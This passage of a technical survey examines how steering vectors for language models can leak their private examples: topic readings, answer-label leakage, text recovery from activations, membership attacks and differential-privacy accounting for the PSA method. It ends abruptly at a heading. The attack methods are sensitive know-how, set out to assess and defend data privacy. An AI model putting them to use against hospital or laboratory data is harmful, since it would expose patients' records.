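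Natural language autoencoders learn without labelled questions. One model describes an activation, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the descriptions reflect addition and subtraction of activations. They combined activations from a single model in the pattern king − man + woman and looked for "queen" in the description. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the target word when the activations came from the words themselves, and hardly any named the subtracted word.

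This is closer to a contrastive vector than a comparison of two models is, but adding two activations and subtracting one leaves all the components that activations share, which a contrastive vector lacks. Bazzani and Mossing avoided this mismatch by adding contrastive vectors for 58 concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and having the autoencoder describe the steered activations. The autoencoder named the concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, on which it had been trained. They tested whether a reader can recover the intended concept and did not look for accidental properties of the examples.

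### Steering with it and studying the text

The recipient can also add the vector to their own copy of the model and see what changes. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this with averages from two datasets, each contrasted with a second set of texts rather than matched answers. They ran 128 everyday instructions through the model without the vector and with it at three strengths. For each instruction, a judge model compared the responses and named the most prominent concept the vector had introduced.

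The first dataset consisted of biomedical questions from PubMedQA, and the contrast set was general instructions. For one model, the judge's answers included scientific studies, immune signalling, mouse models, disease pathogenesis and, oddly, fuel consumption in heavy traffic. A recipient of the vector could easily guess that the examples came from biomedical research.

The second vector contrasted the most harmful responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, with safe ones. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, steering mostly introduced cyberattacks, although the data covered many kinds of harm. The SAE trained on the individual differences at the same layer also had features for explosives, human trafficking and misinformation. In the other three combinations of model and layer, the judge named a much wider range of concepts. The concepts that steering introduces therefore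 depend on the model and layer, and a consistent result can still miss much of what the dataset covers.

The largest study of this kind, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and the model it was tuned from, and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. They applied the logit lens and a related method to these averages, and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

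To measure how much this revealed, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent that had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent could only chat with the two models.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Broad objective identified | Most details identified (grade 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
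| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These averages resemble steering vectors in form, but each is a difference between two models on the same text, whereas a contrastive vector is a difference between two texts in the same model. Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about one subject also pushes the model toward keeping that subject active all the time. In a contrastive pair, the subject appears in both halves and largely cancels. The percentages therefore show how much an average can reveal when the subject doesn't cancel, and they are probably too high for well-matched pairs.

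### Accidental properties of the data

How much of a property survives depends on how unevenly the two halves of the data share it. Suppose a property shifts activations by u, and that it occurs in a fraction p₊ of the wanted texts and p₋ of the unwanted ones. It then adds

(p₊ − p₋) u

to the steering vector. Matched pairs aim for p₊ = p₋, which leaves only the interactions between prompt and answer.

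Answer letters are the simplest case. If the wanted answer is labelled A in every question, the vector contains the whole difference between the activations for A and B. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises the letters to prevent this. If the wanted answer is still A in 60% of questions and B in 40%, the vector contains a fifth of that difference.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the answer letters are not randomised. They derived vectors from NormBank, a dataset of social norms, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering raised the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. After every label moved to a new letter, steering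 still raised the old letter by 3.00 or more, but slightly lowered the label it was supposed to favour. The preference also carried over to options marked X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect.

The effect was strongest in later layers. But on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning of the labels more than the letters. Those vectors came from middle layers, which may explain part of the difference.

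Leaking the answer format does little harm by itself, but it can help an attacker run a membership test, which depends on having the developer's template. If the vector reveals that the questions had three options and that the wanted answer came third, the attacker has fewer templates to try.

A vector can also reveal how labels were distributed in the data. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) derived a vector by contrasting logic questions that a model got right with those it got wrong. The two groups also differed in their answer label, and the vector mostly captured the label. On questions that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had answered with 99.6% accuracy, adding the vector pushed the model to answer "contradiction" and cut accuracy to 40.4%. Using the first principal component instead of the average raised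 accuracy only to 44.2%.

People's characteristics can enter a vector in the same way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction for an image generator, derived from pairs of text prompts. If the prompts mostly describe old men, the direction changes gender as well as age. If a hospital contrasted its patients' records with generic texts instead of using matched pairs, its vector could reflect the patients' typical age or sex.

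Such properties make steering worse, so owners have a practical reason to remove them. In the skewed-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, the skew cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. They then projected the vector onto directions in which the target examples vary and examples of other concepts do not. This lowered the vector's cosine similarity with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and brought the score back to 0.543, without any topic labels. But the method removes a topic only because it also varies among the other concepts' examples, so it would probably keep a topic that occurs only in the target examples.

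### Why differential privacy leaves the topic readable

In the laboratory example, suppose all 400 test prompts concern one pathogen. Each pair contrasts a refusal, the wanted answer, with a hazardous reply, the unwanted one. The prompt's subject largely cancels, but the hazardous replies discuss the pathogen at length and the refusals hardly mention it, so the vector points away from that subject. A recipient would look for the pathogen at the bottom of the vocabulary ranking or in text steered with a negative λ, and would miss it with an ordinary SAE.

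Suppose the laboratory makes the vector differentially private by shortening any difference vector longer than a set length C to length C, then adding random noise to the average. Replacing one pair can then move the average by at most 2C/n before noise is added, and noise with a standard deviation of 10C/n in every direction is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

A recipient who suspects a particular pathogen can build a direction for it from public texts and measure the vector along that direction. Let a be the average contribution of a pair on that pathogen, and k the number of such pairs. The average then has a component of ka/n along the direction. Divided by the noise, this gives

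(ka/n) / (10C/n) = ka / (10C)

The result depends only on the number of pairs on the subject, not on the size of the set. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published values of *a* for real test prompts.

| Pairs on the subject, out of 400 | Signal if a = 0.1C | Signal if a = 0.3C |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 standard deviations | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

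If the recipient tried 50 candidate pathogens, noise alone would produce a signal of 4 standard deviations for at least one of them less than 0.2% of the time. Closely related pathogens would be harder to tell apart because their directions overlap. The recipient would need to compare the vector with a refusal vector derived from examples about other subjects, since refusal in general may have a component along a pathogen's direction.

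The guarantee is working as intended, since it protects single records and changing the laboratory's subject means replacing all 400. With δ at zero, the bound for that change is 400ε instead of ε, which at ε = 1 is loose enough to allow near-certain identification of the subject. To hide the subject as strongly as a single record, the laboratory would need 400 times as much noise, or a standard deviation of 10C in every direction. No difference vector is longer than C, so this much noise would also hide the refusal behaviour, which all the pairs share too. Noise of equal size in every direction can hide the subject and preserve the behaviour only if the subject's component is much smaller than the behaviour's.

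Differential privacy gives some protection to rare subjects. In the table, a recipient could not distinguish 20 prompts about a second pathogen from none. This makes it harder to find out which subjects the testers left out.

To hide the main subject, the laboratory has to change what the examples have in common, for instance by adding refusals on many other subjects. Minder and colleagues tried something similar with fine-tuning and found that mixing in one unrelated document for every ten considerably weakened the traces. Mixing affects an averaged vector less, since adding one unrelated pair for every ten original pairs shrinks the topic's component by only an eleventh. Halving the component takes as many unrelated pairs as original ones.

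### If the purpose is already public

One objection is that owners usually announce what a vector is for. If the laboratory publishes its vector under the pathogen's name, a recipient who recovers that name from the vector learns nothing new.

Owners may leave out sensitive facts about the examples when they announce what a vector does. They could say that it makes a model refuse dangerous biological questions without disclosing that every test prompt concerned one pathogen, or that most concerned one step in its production. A hospital may announce that its vector reflects its doctors' treatment choices without saying that the records came from its HIV clinic. If a recipient can infer the clinic from the vector, a membership test that identifies a patient's record also discloses that patient's diagnosis. Owners may also want to keep their question templates, preferred drugs or proportions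 of different cases private.

Such details are harder to read than the general subject. Even for the narrowly fine-tuned models, where the traces are strong, the best agent identified most of the details in 30% of cases, compared with 91% for the broad objective. For contrastive vectors, the published readings mostly recover a general subject or an answer format. They can also omit subjects that the examples cover. Anyone who relied on the "cyberattacks" reading of the PKU-SafeRLHF vector would have wrongly concluded that the examples did not cover explosives.

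## Recovering the text of the examples

An attacker who reads a steering vector as a whole can learn at best the examples' subject, their format or the rough mix of cases among them. Learning what a patient's record contains requires recovering its words. Researchers can already recover text from ordinary activations, often perfectly, but nobody appears to have done so from an averaged steering vector.

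### Recovering a prompt from its activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one in decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The probability is over the random weights from which training starts.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one choice of weights for which the activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where it is zero, and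 Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training steps can't move the weights into that set.

The theorem gives no minimum distance between activations, so the researchers also measured distances. They made about 5 billion comparisons among the activations of 100,000 prompts and found no collisions, meaning no two activations within one millionth of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair at the middle layer was 0.129 apart.

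The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs one layer's activations at every position of the prompt. The activation at position t depends only on the first t tokens. An attacker who has recovered the first t − 1 tokens can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the next one, run the model, and keep the token whose activation matches. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, this takes at most T × |V| tests. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

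On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. The researchers also tested 10-token prompts on two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. SIPIT again made no errors, and took 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral 7B and 549 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method on GPT-2 Small. They represented the unknown token as a freely adjustable vector and changed it by gradient descent until the model's activation matched the target, then tested the real tokens nearest to that vector. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per token, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token. In their comparison,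 SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token and made no errors.

Most of the slower method's errors fell on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, because the model stores many such tokens as nearly identical vectors. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, and these matter most in a patient's record. The attacker can also check the recovery without seeing the original text, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch about ten orders of magnitude larger than a correct one does.

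### What the attacker lacks with a steering vector

To compute a steering vector, a developer usually keeps only the activation at the last token. The theorem covers this case, so in exact arithmetic that activation still identifies the whole prompt. But the attacker can no longer confirm each token before moving on to the next. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, testing one position at a time takes at most 12.8 million tests, while testing whole prompts could take about 10⁵¹¹. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm that uses only the last activation.

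The developer then subtracts one activation from the other, so in a matched pair the attacker has to identify the prompt from how it interacts with the two answers. SIPIT also probably won't find a prompt that matches the difference. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that adding a difference of average activations to a prompt's activation almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. SIPIT found no match when it was run on such states.

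That result doesn't show the vector is safe to publish, because an attacker can search for pairs of texts instead of single prompts. The proof also requires at least two examples on each side. With a single pair, adding the vector to the activation of the unwanted text gives exactly the activation of the wanted text. Someone who knew a patient's case summary and the generic advice, but not the treatment, could therefore compute the activation for the full private answer, up to rounding.

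When a vector is averaged over many pairs, a correct guess about one pair no longer reproduces it, because the other pairs also contribute. The attacker can confirm a guess exactly only by getting every pair right, and otherwise has to rely on the statistical membership score.

In exact arithmetic, the examples may be identifiable even from their average. Mishra and colleagues point out that a difference of averages is a real-analytic function of the weights. The injectivity argument should therefore extend to sets of examples, except for sets that give the same vector whatever the weights, such as a set and the same set with every example duplicated. Nobody seems to have published this extension. It would also have little bearing on practical recovery, because it relies on numbers with unlimited digits.

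### Text from a single activation

An attacker can recover approximate text from a single activation. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to convert a last-token activation into a few artificial token vectors, from which a second language model generates an approximation of the original text. Training the network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages took seven hours on two A100 chips.

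For passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered about half of the words. The word-overlap score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. Scores were lower for longer passages, falling from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens. The recovered text was usually on the right topic even when much of the wording was wrong.

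The method worked best at layers 10 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Developers often steer at similar depths, so their choice of layer offers no obvious protection.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the Wikipedia-trained network on short clinical summaries containing names, ages and symptoms. The overlap score was 0.34 to 0.37, not far below the score for Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. The topic score fell further, from about 0.85 to about 0.6, and some outputs contained invented details, including an implausible body mass index. An attacker would probably do better by training on medical text.

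Training data for a decoder is easy to produce when the model is public. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder for single activations of Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 2.68 million prompts that the researchers ran through the model. An attacker could do the same for steering vectors by deriving thousands of them from public examples and training a decoder to predict the examples from each vector. This decoder would have less information than Zhao and colleagues had, because subtracting and averaging activations discards some of it.

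### How much text fits in a vector

No method can distinguish two example sets that give the same vector, so the size of the vector limits how much text an attacker can recover from it. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, to specify. Twenty prompts of 100 tokens therefore hold at most

20 × 100 × 17 ≈ 34,000 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough for 38 such prompts.

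Real text takes fewer bits than this because much of it is predictable. If a language model can narrow each next token to the equivalent of 16 equally likely options, a token takes only 4 bits. The table shows both counts for prompts of 100 tokens, excluding the answers. These figures are calculated, and 4 bits per token is illustrative.

| Prompts | Arbitrary tokens | Predictable text |
|---|---|---|
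| 20 | 34,000 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 290 | 492,000 bits | 116,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,700,000 bits | 400,000 bits |

The vector's capacity is also smaller than its storage size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a normally distributed entry carries about 10.5 bits of information, because its order of magnitude is largely predictable. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the part of the vector that depends on the particular examples by a factor of √n, while the rounding error stays about the same size if the examples have a substantial shared part. This removes another ½ log₂ n bits per entry. For 20 pairs, about 8.3 bits per entry remain, or 34,000 in total. That is barely enough to encode 20 prompts of arbitrary tokens, but four times what is needed for predictable text.

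Capacity therefore does not rule out recovering a small set of examples in full. It does rule out fully recovering 290 prompts from one layer's vector, even if the text is predictable and all 65,536 bits are usable. On average, each possible vector would then fit more than 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ equally plausible example sets. Vectors from five layers would together hold up to 327,680 bits, which is enough for 290 predictable prompts but not for 1,000.

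This limit applies only to recovering the whole set. A single prompt takes at most 1,700 bits, so limited capacity doesn't rule out recovering a particular patient's record, however large the set is.

A vector's entries tend to vary together, which further reduces its capacity. If only 200 independent directions remained readable after rounding, and each held 10 bits, the vector would hold 2,000 bits. That is enough for about one prompt of arbitrary tokens or five prompts of predictable text.

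### Telling a reconstruction from a good guess

A language model can write a fluent, plausible patient record without any steering vector, so such a record is not evidence of a leak. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in its survey of attacks that reconstruct a model's training images. The field had no agreed definition of success. Some researchers had objected that a well-known type of attack recovers only a representative image for each class, such as a typical face, rather than an actual training image.

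The survey classifies attackers partly by the data they already have, which may be nothing, data similar to the target set, or data from the same distribution. This matters for measuring success, because an attacker with records from a comparable hospital can guess a lot. A sensible definition, then, is that a reconstruction succeeds to the extent that it beats the best guess from the same background knowledge. If K is that knowledge and v the steering vector, the leak is

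Pr[correct | v, K] − Pr[correct | K]

The tester must decide in advance what counts as correct, for example the right diagnosis or 90% of the words. Suppose 30% of men in their sixties with high blood pressure also have diabetes. An attacker who always guesses diabetes for such patients is right 30% of the time without the vector. If an attack that uses the vector is right 35% of the time, it has gained 5 percentage points.

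Longer texts need a graded comparison. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) compares each reconstructed image with a nearest-neighbour baseline, the most similar image from other data. For a patient's record, the equivalent is the most similar record the attacker already has. As another control, Zhao and colleagues trained their system on activations paired with unrelated texts. It could then rely only on general patterns of language, and its performance collapsed, so most of what it recovered in the main experiment must have come from the activations.

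### Four attacks, from easier to harder

The easiest text to reconstruct is a single unknown field in a record that the attacker otherwise knows. Suppose a patient's former employer has the case summary, knows that the hospital used it, and wants to know which of ten treatments the doctors chose. The employer only has to compute ten difference vectors, one for each treatment, and see which fits the steering vector best. The treatment is also the most exposed part of the record, because it does not cancel in the subtraction.

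The options are similar, however, which weakens the signal. As with membership, the separation between two versions of a record is their Mahalanobis distance divided by √n. Suppose that changing the treatment moves the difference vector a quarter as far as substituting an unrelated patient, and that the test can use 200 directions. The attacker would then choose wrongly between two equally likely treatments 29% of the time with 20 pairs, and 47% of the time with 1,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the distances.

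The size of the set hardly matters if the attacker knows every record but one. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* studies this kind of attacker. Recovering the missing example from a trained image model takes a learned attack, but with an averaged steering vector the attacker can just subtract the known records' contributions and compare the remainder with each possible version of the missing record.

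Choosing examples from a list of candidates is harder, because a longer list produces more false positives. For a vector derived from 20 pairs, again with 200 usable directions, the membership test finds 16 of the 20 members at a false positive rate of 1%. If the list has 1,000 candidates, the test also flags about 10 non-members, so 62% of the flagged candidates are members. With 100,000 candidates, it flags about 1,000 non-members, and fewer than 2% of the flagged candidates are members.

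Wen and colleagues consider reconstructing images this way unrealistic, because the attacker would need a candidate set that contains all the targets. They knew of no one who had tried it. For text, it is sometimes reasonable to assume the attacker has such a set. For example, if a laboratory selects its test prompts from a public list, the attacker can try to solve for the whole selection at once.

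Inverting a vector from a single pair is harder still if the attacker has no candidates, since the search covers all possible texts. It remains practical for very short texts. Suppose both prompts are single tokens, as "Love" and "Hate" might be. There are 16 billion possible pairs, but instead of testing them all, the attacker can compute the activations of all 128,000 tokens, add the steering vector to each, and look for another token's activation close to the result.

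Recovering a long prompt would require a trained decoder like the one Zhao and colleagues built. If the attacker knows the unwanted text, they can recover the activation of the wanted text and decode it directly. If both texts share an unknown prompt, the decoder has only the difference between their activations to work from, and no one seems to have published results for that case. Zhao and colleagues' figures are for whole activations, so they probably overstate how well a decoder would do with only the difference.

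The hardest attack is to recover unknown text from an average over hundreds of pairs. The attacker has no candidate text to score and can't confirm one example without knowing the others. A decoder trained on many vectors might recover phrases that recur across the examples, or fragments of one very unusual example, but it would mostly learn to describe the topic and write typical text about it. Comparing its output with a good guess made from the topic alone is therefore most important for this attack.

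The number of pairs can change this order. In the calculation above, filling in a field works little better than chance with 1,000 pairs, whereas a single-pair vector has no other examples to obscure the text. Trained vectors could also leak more text than averaged ones, particularly when trained on one or a few examples. Subramani and colleagues stored sentences in vectors on purpose, but nobody seems to have tested whether a vector trained to change behaviour also stores sentences by accident.

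### Warnings about extraction

The two main papers on private steering warn that attackers could extract the contents of examples, but neither tests whether they can. Goel and colleagues give this risk as a motivation, but test only whether an attacker can tell that a given example was used to derive the vector. Ngong and colleagues include the extraction of sensitive attributes in their threat model for multimodal vectors.

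Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical attack that they did not test. An attacker tells the steered model that a patient called Bob has high blood pressure, and the model replies that Bob is a 65-year-old man who also has a history of diabetes. In their privacy experiment, the attacker instead tries to tell whether a vector came from a dataset with a planted canary or from one without it. Success shows that the canary affected the vector, but not that an attacker could recover an unknown patient's history.

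Yang and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that attackers may reconstruct private data, one by Goel and colleagues and the other *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024). The second paper uses steering to recover facts that developers had tried to remove from a model's weights. The attackers make the steering vectors themselves from questions they already have, so there are no secret examples to recover from the vectors. The method recovered facts about Harry Potter but failed to recover details about authors whom a dataset's creators had invented.

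## Adding noise to an averaged vector and counting the privacy cost

An owner can't test a vector against every possible attack, but differential privacy limits all attacks on single records. The simplest way to make an averaged vector differentially private is to add random noise before anyone outside sees it. Goel and colleagues do this with an algorithm called PSA (Private Steering for LLM Alignment).

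### The PSA algorithm

The noise has to hide the effect of replacing any one record, however unusual. Difference vectors have no natural maximum length, so a sufficiently odd record could move the average by any amount. PSA therefore limits their length first. The owner chooses a clip length C for each layer, and the algorithm rescales every difference vector d:

d̄ = d / max(C, ‖d‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d. A difference vector of length C or more comes out with length 1, and one of length C/2 comes out with length ½. PSA then averages the n rescaled vectors and adds an independent random number to every entry, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

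v = (1/n) Σ d̄ᵢ + N(0, σ²)

Replacing one record changes one term of the sum. The old and new terms both have length at most 1, so they are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, at a distance of 2. The average therefore moves by at most 2/n. This maximum is the sensitivity, and it determines the noise:

σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise whose standard deviation, σ, is proportional to the sensitivity. Because σ is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, n, doubling n halves the noise needed.

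Most of the experiments use 1,000 pairs and σ = 0.02. In this setting, one record can move the average by at most 0.002, and the noise along the direction of that movement is at least ten times as large. The component for the behaviour that all the pairs share can have a length of up to 1, which is 50 times the noise along its direction. A noisy vector can therefore still steer a model while hiding its individual examples.

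Dividing by C has no effect on privacy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the same method for synthetic text but skip the division, so the sensitivity is 2C/n and the noise is C times as large. They rescale the vector to length 1 after adding the noise.

### Why further queries cost nothing

PSA draws the noise once and stores the resulting vector. Every answer from the steered model depends on the private examples only through that vector, so the guarantee covers any number of answers. This property, called post-processing, lets an owner work out the total privacy loss before deploying the model.

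The privacy protection depends on using the same noisy vector every time. If a service drew fresh noise for each query, an attacker could average many answers and the noise would gradually cancel. The noise must also stay secret. If the code were published with a fixed random seed, as researchers often do so that others can reproduce their results, anyone could regenerate the noise and subtract it.

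### What five layers cost

Goel and colleagues steer Llama 2 at layers 11 to 15, so they release five vectors derived from the same examples. They set δ to 1/(5n) for each layer, which is 0.0002 for 1,000 pairs. Solving the formula for ε gives

ε = 2√(2 ln 6,250) / (1,000 × 0.02) ≈ 0.42

per layer. The simplest way to combine several private releases is to add up their values of ε and δ. For five layers this gives ε ≈ 2.1 and δ = 0.001. (The published total is 2.0, because it multiplies a rounded 0.4 by five.)

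Simple addition gives a bound that holds for any five private procedures, even in the worst case. Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound. Together, the five vectors form one vector of 20,480 entries. Replacing a record moves each of the five parts by at most 2/n, so by Pythagoras it moves the whole vector by at most √5 × 2/n, rather than 5 × 2/n. The noise is still independent in every entry with the same σ, so the five layers amount to a single Gaussian release with a sensitivity of 0.0045. At the same total δ of 0.001, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.84.

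That formula is itself loose. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition. It depends on the sensitivity and the noise only through their ratio. For PSA with five layers this noise ratio is

μ = √5 × (2/n) / σ

and the release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For 1,000 pairs μ is 0.22, and the smallest ε that satisfies the condition at δ = 0.001 is about 0.52. The same vectors, with the same noise, are thus four times as private by this measure as the published total suggests.

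Goel and colleagues considered a better-known improvement on simple addition, called advanced composition, and rejected it because it helps only with many layers. That is correct for private procedures in general, but a tighter rule exists for Gaussian noise, which they use. *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) states that the noise ratios of separate Gaussian releases combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses the same rule for diffusion models, which generate data through many noisy steps, because adding ε and δ overstates the loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state their theorem with simple addition, but compute the noise in their experiments with a software library that does tighter accounting.

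Balle and Wang also point out that the ordinary formula for σ is proven only for ε below 1. For two of the datasets that Goel and colleagues used, ε is above this limit, at 1.08 and 1.32 per layer. Their noise is still sufficient, because the exact condition gives ε of about 0.73 and 0.91 at the same δ.

A total δ of 0.001 may be too large when n is 1,000. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because each record has only a 1/n chance of being exposed. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, and the same release also satisfies the definition at much smaller values of δ. At δ = 0.00001, the exact ε is about 0.82 for 1,000 pairs and about 3.2 for the smallest dataset, which has 290 pairs.

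### Reading the noise ratio

A single noise ratio μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs and is easier to interpret than any of them. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one, and knows that the last is one of two candidates. Along the line between the two possible averages, the attacker sees one normally distributed number whose mean depends on which candidate is in the set. The two possible means are at most μ standard deviations apart, so identifying the record is at least as hard as deciding which of two normal distributions produced a single draw, when their means differ by μ standard deviations.

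*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) bases a definition of privacy on this comparison. It describes a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline, and 3 as basically non-private. A μ of 6 provides almost no privacy guarantee. If the attacker's two error rates are equal, neither can be lower than Φ(−μ/2).

The table applies this to the seven behaviours that Goel and colleagues tested. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas above, with the total δ kept at 1/n.

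| Behaviour | Pairs | Published ε | Exact ε | Noise ratio | Lowest equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, hallucination | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 45% |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 45% |
| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 35% |

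The difference matters most for the small sets. An ε of 6.6 alone would allow an attack with error rates below 1%. With the noise actually added to the corrigibility vectors, an attack can at best achieve error rates of 35%, or find 6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

A typical attacker would do even worse, because they don't know the other records. The rescaled difference vectors have a total variance of at most 1 across all directions. Under Azize and Basu's rule for noisy averages, noise of 0.02 in an average of 1,000 pairs leaves the membership test with the equivalent of at most 2.5 usable directions per layer, out of 4,096. With all five layers, the separation between typical members and non-members is then at most about 0.11 standard deviations, and each error rate is about 48%.

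The protection depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 20 pairs and the same σ, one record can move each average by 0.1, and the noise ratio is 11. This gives almost no protection. An attacker who knew the other 19 records could choose between two candidates for the last one with an error rate of about one in 100 million, if the candidates' difference vectors were as far apart as the clipping allows. Reaching a noise ratio of 0.5 would take a σ of 0.45 with 20 pairs, or 447 pairs with a σ of 0.02.

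An owner with many records can improve the guarantee by using a random sample of them, provided nobody learns which records are in it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give the rule. If the sample contains a fraction q of the records, δ falls to qδ and ε falls to

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records and samples 1,000. With an exact ε of 0.52 at δ = 0.001, the sampled release has an ε of about 0.07 at δ = 0.0001. Averaging all 10,000 with the same noise would give slightly stronger privacy, with an ε of about 0.05. Sampling is mainly useful when running every record through the model would take too long.

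### Several records from one person

All of these figures apply to the protection of one record, and the guarantee is weaker for a patient who supplied several. Dong and colleagues prove that the noise ratio for a group of k records is kμ, where μ is the ratio for one record. For a patient who supplied five of the 1,000 pairs, the ratio rises from 0.22 to 1.1, just past borderline, and the exact ε at δ = 0.001 rises sevenfold, from 0.52 to 3.6.

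The hospital could limit each patient to one pair, or average each patient's difference vectors before clipping so that every patient counts once. Neither step by itself improves the noise ratio. If 200 patients supplied five pairs each, both methods leave an average over 200 patients, and the ratio at σ = 0.02 is again 1.1. The protection depends on the number of patients, so a hospital that calculates with the number of records will overestimate it. Both methods are still useful when contributions are uneven, because otherwise the noise must be large enough to protect the patient with the most records.

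*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends protecting all of a person's data as the safest default, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*. The owner also has to decide whose data it is, because the preferred treatments in the hospital's pairs reveal something about the doctors as well as the patients. For a doctor who treated 100 of the 1,000 cases, the noise ratio is 22, so the vector may show quite clearly whether that doctor's decisions were used to derive it.

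### Repeated releases and settings chosen on private data

Suppose the hospital derives a new vector every month as records arrive, and a patient's record stays in the set for a year. Twelve releases with fresh noise have a combined noise ratio of √12 × 0.22, or about 0.77. To keep the total at 0.22, the hospital would have to increase σ by a factor of √12 from the start. Vectors for different models or behaviours add to the total in the same way if they come from the same records.

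The count also assumes that the clip length, the layers and the steering strength do not depend on the private examples. The clip length, C, is the most sensitive of these. Goel and colleagues warn that setting C to the length of the longest difference vector, so that nothing is clipped, leaks information. Suppose one patient's difference vector has length 20 and no other is longer than 10. Removing this patient lowers C from 20 to 10, which doubles the length of every other rescaled vector. If the average had length 0.3, it would grow to about 0.6, a change about 150 times the 0.002 that the noise is designed to hide.

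Goel and colleagues suggest estimating C from a small public dataset or tuning it. If the owner tunes C, the guarantee holds only if they also account for what the tuning reveals. They must do the same if they try several layers or strengths on private test questions and keep the best. Choosing one of eight strengths reveals at most three bits, so the practical risk is probably small, but the stated ε does not include this leak.

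An owner might also draw ten noisy vectors and publish the one that steers best. If the tests use only public questions, counting all ten vectors as released gives a valid privacy bound, with a noise ratio of √10 × 0.22, or 0.71, but counting only the published one does not.

### How large the noise is

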